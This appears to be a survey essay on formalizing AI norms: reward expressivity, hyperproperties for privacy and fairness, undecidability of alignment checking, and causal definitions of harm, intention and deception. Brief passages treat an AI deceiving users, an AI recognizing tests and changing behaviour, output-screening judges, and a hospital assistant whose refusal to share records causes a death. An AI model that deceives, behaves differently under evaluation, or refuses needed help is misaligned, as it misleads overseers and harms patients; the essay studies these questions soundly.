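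To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward could capture, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real norms aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this how many of them are affected. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a known environment or determine that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may be unable to choose a suitable reward.

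### Priorities, gambles and the ability to stop

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task that designers often want. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal. A learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the better of two imperfect policies higher.

Some tasks combine several objectives. Suppose a hospital wants its AI assistant to protect confidentiality first and answer quickly second, so that speed only breaks ties. A single Markov reward can provably reproduce a combination of several rewards only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, and a strict priority isn't. However heavily the hospital weights confidentiality, some policy will leak with a tiny extra probability, reply much faster and get a higher total. The same theorem rules out "answer as quickly as possible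 while keeping expected leaks below this limit", except in trivial cases.

The second kind of task involves risk. An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of 11 points to a certain 5, because the average is 5.5. Economists represent caution by transforming the payoffs so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't apply this transformation to the total over a whole run, because if two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same way, one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, and an agent would accept the same gambles under both.

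The third kind of task is about what the agent could do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep return possible, whether or not it ever returns. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalize them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference to the task. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer would first have to find those states, which is exploration the agent was supposed to do.

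Linear temporal logic describes only what actually happens in a run, so it can't express requirements about what could happen. Suppose the hospital requires that a nurse can always stop the assistant. If nobody ever presses the stop button, the run looks the same whether or not the button works. Computation tree logic can express many requirements of this kind, because it describes the different futures open to a system at each point.

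Other tasks need other remedies:

| Task | Why a Markov reward fails | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Always go in the same direction | It can't refer to earlier steps | Temporal logic, or a reward machine |
| Confidentiality first, then speed | It allows only weighted sums | An objective with ranked rewards |
| Avoid gambles | It can't change how totals compare | A risk-sensitive objective |
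| Always be able to return | It ignores what is merely possible | Computation tree logic, or a reward that depends on the possible moves |

A reward machine is a small automaton that records relevant facts about the past and sets the reward based on them. In the corridor, it would record the robot's first direction and give one point for each step in that direction. In temporal logic, the requirement is one line, "always clockwise or always anticlockwise", where "always" applies to each half separately. Researchers have trained agents on such formulas, and Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for ranked rewards, limits on one reward, risk-sensitive objectives and some tasks about possibility.

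Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 specification languages, checking for each pair whether one could express every ranking of policies that the other could. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express rankings the other can't. A temporal formula can only pass or fail a run, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best. Reward machines can, but their scores change only slightly when the policy changes slightly, while the probability of satisfying a temporal formula can change abruptly. For example, if requests keep coming forever, an assistant that never leaks a record satisfies "never leak" with probability 1, but one that leaks one record in a thousand is certain to leak eventually, so its probability is 0.

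*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) nevertheless calls reward machines less expressive than temporal logic, on the grounds that they can't express requirements on infinite sequences. The two claims are compatible because they use different measures of expressiveness. The 2026 work compares languages by which runs they can single out, while Subramani and colleagues compare them by how they can rank policies, which the numbers in a reward machine affect. The most expressive options in Subramani and colleagues' comparison include arbitrary rankings of policies, which can capture nearly any objective. They suspect that no current method can optimize such objectives in general.

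### Leaks that no single run reveals

Some norms are beyond linear temporal logic for a different reason, which is that no single run can break them. Suppose callers ask three assistants about a patient who may or may not have HIV:

- The first always replies "I can't say."
- The second always replies "Please ring the ward."
- The third replies "I can't say" if the patient has HIV, and "Please ring the ward" if not.

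The first two reveal nothing. Anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the third, although each of its replies is harmless on its own.

Any formula of linear temporal logic that is true of the first two assistants is also true of the third. A system satisfies such a formula if all its runs do, and every run of the third assistant is also a possible run of the first or the second. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) gives average response time as another requirement that isn't a property of single runs. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that even standard logics with branching futures can't make the necessary comparison.

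A requirement that compares runs is a hyperproperty, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008. While an ordinary property defines a set of acceptable runs, a hyperproperty defines which sets of runs are acceptable, so it applies to everything a system might do as a whole. The oldest well-known example is non-interference, from 1982, which requires that an outsider would observe the same thing if the people with secret access had done nothing.

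*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which extends linear temporal logic with "for all runs" and "there is a run". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, uses it to define several versions of non-interference. The simplest, adapted to a caller who asks one question at the start, is:

for all runs r and s: ( question in r = question in s ) → always ( reply in r = reply in s )

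The third assistant fails this test because the same question gets different replies when the diagnosis changes. But so does any chatbot that varies its wording at random, even if it never looks at a record. Generalized non-interference allows random variation. It requires that for any two runs r and s, there is a third run that combines the secret information from r with the caller's questions and the replies from s. Replies may therefore vary, as long as any reply that is possible with one diagnosis is possible with every other.

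This version is too weak for a chatbot in a different way, because it restricts which replies are possible but not how often each is given. An assistant that says "I can't say" to 99% of callers when the patient has HIV, and to 1% when the patient doesn't, satisfies it, even though hearing that reply is strong evidence that the patient has HIV. A hospital would also have to exempt callers who are entitled to the record, since the replies they get should depend on it. HyperLTL can express policies with such exemptions, but the hospital has to specify who is entitled to what.

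### Fairness as a comparison

Fairness norms have the same structure. One requires that two applicants who are alike in all relevant respects get similar decisions. Finding a violation requires searching over pairs of applicants, so *CertiFair* (2022) treats this norm as a hyperproperty. It joins two copies of a neural network into one larger network and checks the larger network with standard tools.

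Counterfactual fairness instead requires, for example, that a decision about a woman would have been the same had she been a man. Changing only the sex on her form may not be the right test, because a man with her abilities might have had a different career. The right comparison requires a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations used to work out what would happen if some variable were set differently. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) presents a proof system for this norm that attaches causal labels to the variables and tests whether the classifier's results stay the same when they vary.

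Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the most similar runs in which its condition holds. In their example, a recruiter secretly chooses a preferred job and gender each round, and an applicant gets an offer only if both match. In one run, a woman applies for an IT job while the recruiter wants a woman for sales. Had she applied for sales, she would have got the offer. She knows this if the system reveals the recruiter's preferences afterwards; otherwise, she knows only that she should have done something differently. Their logic can express the requirement that rejected applicants always know what would have got them an offer.

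The similarity relation counts one run as closer to the actual run than another if the facts it changes are a subset of those the other changes. In this small model, gender and job are independent, so changing the gender does not change the job. Whether that is the right comparison for a real applicant depends on how gender affects careers, and whoever specifies the norm has to decide this before a machine can check the norm. Counterfactual definitions of harm depend on the same kind of choice.

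### From stating a property to deciding it

A formula can express a norm exactly even when no algorithm can determine whether a given system obeys it. For finite-state systems, though, model checking always gives an answer in principle, both for HyperLTL and for the logic that Finkbeiner and Siber use in their hiring example. A model checker can verify the simplest version of non-interference by running two copies of the system side by side and treating them as one. According to Finkbeiner, each switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" in a norm's formula adds another exponential increase in the computation required.

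Deciding whether any system could satisfy a norm (satisfiability) is harder than checking whether a given system does. Finkbeiner reports that satisfiability is undecidable in general for HyperLTL formulas that begin with "for all runs" and continue with "there is a run", as generalized non-interference does. So a tool that can always check a finite system against a privacy norm of this form may be unable to determine whether the norm contradicts itself.

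No algorithm can check every program against even a norm as simple as never disclosing a patient's record. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then discloses a record. The second program discloses the record if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could check every program against this norm would solve the halting problem.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to a "judge", a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No checker can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would return true for all its outputs. The paper also sketches a proof in which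 a program runs the checker on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the checker passes it and only acceptable outputs if the checker fails it.

Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that decides a non-trivial property for every program, so a particular program may still have a proof of safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. The paper rightly points out that the theorem covers only behaviour, and that a machine can easily check properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. It also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given system of axioms. An engineer who cannot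 find a proof for one of those programs can redesign it.

Real systems are also bounded. A neural network with a fixed input size always finishes running, so a checker could in principle try every input, as Melo and colleagues observe. There are 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. With only 1,000 bits, about enough for a text message, that is roughly 10³⁰¹ cases, far more than any computer could try.

Cleverer methods avoid trying every case, but they can still be impractical in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several relevant results. Checking simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. For one idealized type of transformer, the design behind most language models, checking is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.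 Checking a finite system against a formula of linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, which is also thought to be intractable in the worst case, but engineers routinely do this for large industrial systems. As Großmann notes, worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. One way is to start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Another is to run the judge on each output and replace anything it rejects with a safe default, such as a refusal. If the model and the judge always finish, every output passes the judge's check, however the model works. An agent that calls a model in a loop may never finish, so it also needs a limit on the number of steps.

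A filter like this checks one exchange at a time, so it would pass both replies of the assistant that gives away the HIV diagnosis, unless the hospital made the judge stricter than the norm and allowed only one standard reply. The filter can also be no better than its judge. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty, and their proofs assume that one is already available.

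## Definitions of harm, deception and intention

A judge that screens an AI system's outputs needs a standard for rejecting them. People often ask that the system not harm or deceive anyone. Researchers have defined harm and deception mathematically by comparing what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Applying these definitions therefore requires a model of events that never took place.

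### The comparative account of harm

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This works well in simple cases. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient is sick for a week, the patient would have been better off without the drug, so the nurse harmed her. But the philosopher Ben Bradley thought the account had two very serious problems, and concluded that the notion of harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace.

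The first problem is preemption. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

The second is that failing to benefit someone is different from harming them. For example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

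AI systems can raise both problems. An assistant might leak a record an hour before a hacker would have published it, or give a patient a decent answer when it could have given an excellent one.

### Causal models

Formal definitions of harm use causal models, as counterfactual fairness does. Some of the variables in a causal model get their values from outside it, and equations determine the rest. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

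Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, model Batman's death with five variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- H: Batman has a heart attack.
- C: The cannonball hits him.
- S = H: The heart attack kills him.
- K = C and not S: The cannonball kills him.
- D = S or K: He dies.

In the story, H and C are both 1, so S is 1, K is 0 and D is 1. If we set H to 0, S becomes 0 but K becomes 1, so Batman still dies. The heart attack therefore fails the "but-for" test, which requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause.

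Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation also lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so we can hold K at 0. If we then set H to 0, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

This works because the model has separate variables for the two ways of dying. With only H, C and D, we would have nothing useful to hold fixed. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that equations of this kind can't represent time, can't express "every" or "some", and don't distinguish actions from their effects. They define causes in a logic of action sequences. Their test deletes the earliest actions, drops any later ones made impossible, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. To keep the definition simple, they leave out some features that earlier accounts combined.

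### A definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person affected. They also add a default utility, which is the level below which an outcome can count as a harm. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2:** The act, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

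It strictly harms them if a third condition also holds for the same alternative:

- **H3:** If the person acting had chosen the alternative, and we hold nothing else fixed, the outcome would have been no worse than the actual one.

H1 is meant to separate harm from failure to benefit, and H2 to handle preemption. H3 sets aside acts that prevented something worse.

Suppose a customer leaves a waiter no tip. The waiter's utility is 1 with a tip and 0 without. H2 holds, because leaving no tip, rather than leaving one, caused an outcome worth 0 rather than 1. H1 depends on the default:

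| Default utility | H1 | H2 | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True, since 0 is below 1 | True | Yes |
| 0 | False, since 0 is not below 0 | True | No |

A default of 1 seems right in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and a default of 0 seems right in European countries where nobody expects a tip, even though the causal facts and the utilities are the same in both places. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. For example, if an AI system misses a tumour and the patient dies, the family and the hospital might agree on every fact and still choose different defaults.

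The definition is also sensitive to which options the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take control, so it doesn't alert the driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1.

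The manufacturer's model has two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing:

- H1 holds, since 0.5 is below 1.
- H2 holds. Bob didn't in fact hit the stationary car, so we may hold that fixed. If we then change "steer into the fence" to "do nothing", he hits neither and his utility is 1.
- H3 fails. If we hold nothing fixed and the system does nothing, Bob hits the stationary car and his utility is 0.

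So the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he would have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him, so his model adds a third option, "alert Bob", which leads to a utility of 1. With that option, all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him, even though the crash, the utilities and the default haven't changed. A manufacturer that writes its own safety specification therefore has a reason to list few options.

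Causal models also rule out backtracking, which is reasoning from a changed action to a change in what caused it. The system steers into the fence only when something is in the way, so backtracking would lead us to conclude that if it hadn't steered, the road would have been clear. In a causal model, changing what the system does leaves the stationary car where it was. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats the inability to backtrack as a limitation, and extends Halpern and Pearl's definition to any framework that defines counterfactuals. For judging harm, though, the restriction seems helpful, since we want to know what the system should have done about the car that was there.

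### A definition with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the comparative account. They choose a default action and measure how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken it:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The maximum ensures that cases where the person would have been worse off count as zero instead of cancelling out harms to others.

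Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. The researchers say doctors still prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

Let survival have utility 1 and death 0, and let the default action be no treatment. Treatment 1 then causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of these would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. This assumes that patients who react badly to Treatment 2 are as likely as others to recover without it.

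Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, get different numbers. They measure harm by taking the default utility or the utility of the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracting the actual utility. They set the default at being cured and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die and Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including people the disease would have killed anyway, as in the Batman case. By the same method, we find that doing nothing harms 46%, because 50% die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those.

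| Option | Survive | Harmed, with "no treatment" as default action | Harmed, with "cured" as default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Both definitions favour Treatment 1 over Treatment 2, but they disagree completely about doing nothing.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default action by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 raises survival by 30 percentage points with no harm. Treatment 2 also raises it by 30 points, but with 40 points of benefit and 10 of harm, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two. To make the agent prefer Treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent is.

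They also prove that ordinary objectives can't reliably replace this penalty. Suppose an objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, as ordinary rewards do. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help. A designer who knows the environment can still penalize deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily, but no such penalty works in every environment.

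The penalty can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, to calculate that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% but reduce the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Objections from both sides

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful by this measure. A doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the drug did no harm by this measure. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and carries no moral approval. Comparing the prescription with no drug shows whether the drug harmed the patient, while comparing it with the guidelines shows whether the doctor was negligent. This is a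 good answer, but it means someone has to choose which question to ask before using the formula.

Beckers and colleagues also object to "no treatment" as a default, because a hospital could then avoid all harm by treating nobody. This isn't quite fair, since Richens and colleagues don't propose minimizing harm alone. With their penalty, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent would choose Treatment 2 if λ is below 3. But in their aripiprazole example, Richens and colleagues try λ values of 10 and 100, and say a relatively large λ is appropriate there. With either value, an agent that couldn't use Treatment 1 would withhold Treatment 2, even though it raises survival from 50% to 80%.

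Richens and colleagues have counterexamples of their own. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to rescue him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, that sniper would have held fire, but a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer couldn't have saved him. However, the second sniper didn't in fact fire, and Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold that fixed, the same move that gave the right answer about Batman. If we then change the officer's decision, neither sniper fires and the soldier lives. The definition therefore wrongly implies that the officer harmed the soldier, and strictly harmed him, since a rescue attempt would have turned out no worse.

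In another case, Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague replaces it. If the default is that Bob has the money he started with, H1 fails, so under the definition the theft didn't harm him.

The same causal equations can describe two stories that we judge differently. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, a woman shoots Bob dead to spare him from a captor who was about to torture him to death. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the woman didn't. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by choosing which causal paths to count. They ignore the first thief's effect on the second thief, but include the woman's effect on the captor. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose the paths. Their own definition has the same difficulty, because it can separate the two stories only if we choose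 a much lower default for the second. With either definition, we have to add the moral difference ourselves because the equations don't contain it.

Applying the definition can also take a lot of computation. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding whether an act caused harm is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. A checker may have to try every set of variables that it could hold fixed, and 20 variables have more than a million such sets. Richens and colleagues add that the definition can't handle their aripiprazole model, in which the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues answer that most models of harm will be small, and that the but-for test, which takes much less computation, is often enough. That may be true of a court case about one crash, but it is less reassuring for a system that has to screen thousands of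 varied requests, since somebody would need to build a small model for each kind.

### Harm to many people

A policy can harm some people and help others, so its designers need a way to add up harms. Beckers and colleagues start with a simple sum and apply it to a familiar case. Five patients will die without organ transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. They say that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This result requires setting the patients' default at dying. If their "current state" instead means being alive, their deaths fall below the default, killing Billy would have prevented them, and leaving him alone harms five people.

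Beckers and colleagues add further adjustments to the sum. One is a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on an identifiable group, which requires someone to list the groups and decide how much inequality is too much. Another is a function that changes how much small probabilities count. In their example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, which lowers the expected harm. Most people still prefer to drive at the limit, and the function can match that preference by treating the risk as zero. However, a safety specification might be expected to correct such habits instead of copying them. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to weigh how people behave against how they should.

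### What a clinical trial cannot show

Nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. In a trial of Treatment 2, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients would survive. These figures are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 20%. The rate is 0 if everyone who died after treatment would have died anyway, and 20% if all of them would have lived without it. A trial of Treatment 1 would produce the same figures, so the difference between the two treatments comes entirely from the causal model.

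*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares outcomes for the same individual. It defines the harm rate of an action as the share of people who would do better under an alternative, even though the alternative is worse on average. Estimating this share requires assumptions about how each person's two outcomes are related.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, identify a different problem, which arises when there are more than two options. They invent three ways of dealing with tuberculosis and number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

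| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics make at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics make at most half worse off than strong ones would. A hospital willing to adopt any new treatment that helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics make at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

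The ranking is circular because the rule counts how many patients lose and ignores how much they lose. This is a good reason not to use the probability of harm alone as a target, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues' rule, which measures the size of each loss and scores every option against one default action, so its rankings can't be circular.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which a trial can estimate without knowing what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment. The ranking of treatments depends on the utilities chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed. Comparing averages also rates Treatments 1 and 2 as equally good. Anyone who thinks it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save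 one will want a measure that separates them, but such a measure requires assumptions that no trial can test.

### Intention and deception

The rule "do not deceive the user" forbids misleading people on purpose but not honest mistakes, so a definition of deception needs a definition of intention. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined intention in causal models in 2018, and Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in a similar framework in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarizes the shared idea that an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. To test whether an agent intended an outcome, we guarantee that outcome whatever the agent does. If the agent would then switch to the alternative, it chose its original policy to get that outcome.

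The paper's example is a war game. A defender knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the attacker doesn't. The attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats, so the defender holds its ground even when it is weak. Suppose the defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its army, which is retreating if it is weak. A weak defender's scores are:

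| Choice | The attacker responds to what it sees | The attacker never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold its ground (bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 |

Bluffing is the better choice when the attacker responds to what it sees, but the defender would do better to retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack. The defender therefore bluffs in order to prevent the attack. As in the Batman case, the test holds one thing fixed while changing another, but here it uses the utilities of the agent whose conduct we are judging.

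An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The weak defender meets all three conditions for the proposition "the defender is strong". If it had believed that its army was strong, it would not have met the third condition.

As stated, these conditions don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a patient wrongly thinks that a form is due today. The hospital's assistant knows that it is due next week but wants forms early, so it sends her a truthful reminder that she hasn't submitted it, and she rushes to do so. The assistant intentionally caused her decision, and she has a false belief that the assistant doesn't share, so the definition counts this as deception. Some people would agree, while others would say that the assistant only took advantage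 of her mistake.

Applying the definition to an AI system also means attributing goals and beliefs to it. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so we don't have to settle whether the system has a mind. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would act differently after seeing that the claim was false. An AI system is easier to test than a patient, because engineers can run it again under different conditions. They would have to make sure it doesn't recognize the test and change its behaviour.

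Watching a system's behaviour reveals much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the environment where we observe it. Many internal models still fit the same behaviour, so an observer can only narrow the system's beliefs about the harm it causes to a range. In the treatment example, a medical AI that predicted survival perfectly could believe that Treatment 2 harms nobody, or that it harms 20% of patients.

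The result for fairness is stronger. Bellot and colleagues say that a system "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model, changing a person's sex or race would make no difference to the expected utility of its decisions. Any behaviour is compatible with this, so an observer can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair. Observing a system in several environments helps predict its behaviour in new ones, but only if we also know something about what it is trying to maximize.

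### What the definitions take as given

These definitions fix the calculation. Two people who enter the same model and the same values will get the same verdict, which is more than the ordinary word "harm" can offer. But they have to agree on the inputs first:

| Definition | Inputs that someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Harm, with a default utility | Variables, equations, available options, utilities, default utility |
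| Harm, with a default action | Variables, equations, utilities, default action, and sometimes which causal paths count |
| Intention | A causal model, the alternative policy, the agent's goals and beliefs |
| Deception | Everything that intention needs, the other party's beliefs, and whether the proposition is true |

Experiments can test some of the equations, but they can't determine which default is right. Some philosophers argue that no list of inputs could specify harm completely.

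In the earlier example, a woman's brother has collapsed abroad, and the hospital's assistant refuses to send the list of his medicines because nobody has recorded an emergency. The foreign doctor gives him a drug that reacts badly with one of them, and he dies. The refusal harmed him if the default utility is that of being alive, but only failed to benefit him if it is that of a patient whom the hospital has no duty to help. The harm is zero if the default action is "refuse unless the patient has consented", but it is the loss of his life if the default action is "do what a nurse would do" and a nurse would have sent the list. Before a machine can check the rule "do not harm patients" in this case, the hospital has to decide what it owes a patient who is in another country.

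## Words whose meaning rules cannot settle in advance

A hospital could try to settle every such decision in advance with a rulebook that defines "patient", "harm", "emergency" and all its other terms. Philosophers have doubted since the 1940s that anyone could finish such a rulebook. A computer scientist recently claimed to prove that no specification of harm can be complete, but the proof is weaker than the philosophers' arguments.

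### Open texture

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold had always worked, but we can't use it to decide whether this substance is gold. Chemists could add a clause about radiation, but somebody could then find a substance that is odd in another way. Waismann said a word has open texture if, however carefully we define it, an unforeseen case could leave us unsure whether to apply it. He thought that most words for things in the world have open texture and that mathematical terms don't. The lengths of a triangle's three sides, for example, completely determine its shape.

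A word's application can be unclear for other reasons too, and they have different remedies:

| Problem | Hospital example | What the formalizer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the word has several separate meanings | "Discharge" can mean sending a patient home or fluid from a wound | Specify the meaning |
| Vagueness: the word has familiar borderline cases | "Elderly" | Choose a cut-off, such as 75 |
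| Deliberate standard: the author leaves the decision to someone else | "Take reasonable care" | Name the person who decides |
| Open texture: the word may meet a case that nobody foresaw | "Emergency" | Decide when the case arises |

Legislators who write "reasonable care" knowingly leave the term open, because they would rather have a judge look at the facts of each accident than list every precaution in advance. By contrast, someone who writes a definition with open texture may believe it is finished.

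Suppose the hospital defines an emergency as a life-threatening condition that needs treatment within 24 hours, which removes most of the vagueness. It then buys software that forecasts cardiac arrests, and the software predicts a 70% chance that a woman with no symptoms will have one tonight. She is asleep on a long flight, and the airline's doctor asks for her record. The definition doesn't settle whether a forecast of cardiac arrest counts as a "condition". Nobody had to decide this when the hospital wrote the definition, because no such forecasts existed.

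Open texture affects the input predicates of a formalization and leaves its logic unchanged. In "always ( disclose(p) → consent(p) or emergency(p) )", the arrow and the "or" have fixed meanings, but it can be unclear whether a situation counts as an emergency. A programmer can define "emergency" in terms of "condition" and "life-threatening", but those then become the input predicates, and they have open texture too.

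### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought this idea into the study of law. In 1958 he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, he said, a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule and has to make a choice.

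Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains why legislators can't remove the penumbra by drafting more carefully. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided too. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting cars through. They had never thought about a child's electric toy car, so they had not decided whether quiet also mattered more than children's fun. A definition that covers every future case would decide such questions before anyone knew what was at stake.

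A formal definition settles cases that the legislators never decided. If the city's program counts anything with wheels and a motor as a vehicle, it bans the toy car and electric wheelchairs, and both bans look like the legislators' decisions.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, had already replied in 1958 that a rule's wording doesn't settle the cases in Hart's core any more than those in his penumbra. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller's second example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off while sitting upright. Another man settles down on a bench with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls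 asleep. Going by the words alone, the passenger broke the rule and the man with the pillow didn't. Fuller concluded that we interpret a rule by asking what it is for, even in cases that seem easy.

Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can help determine what the rule means in a particular case. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that Fuller's example depends on the ordinary meaning Fuller wanted to do without. The truck is a puzzle only because everyone agrees that it is a vehicle. Whether officials may depart from a rule's plain meaning when the result is silly is a separate question, on which legal systems can reasonably differ. Some accept occasional silly results to avoid letting every official decide what the rules are for.

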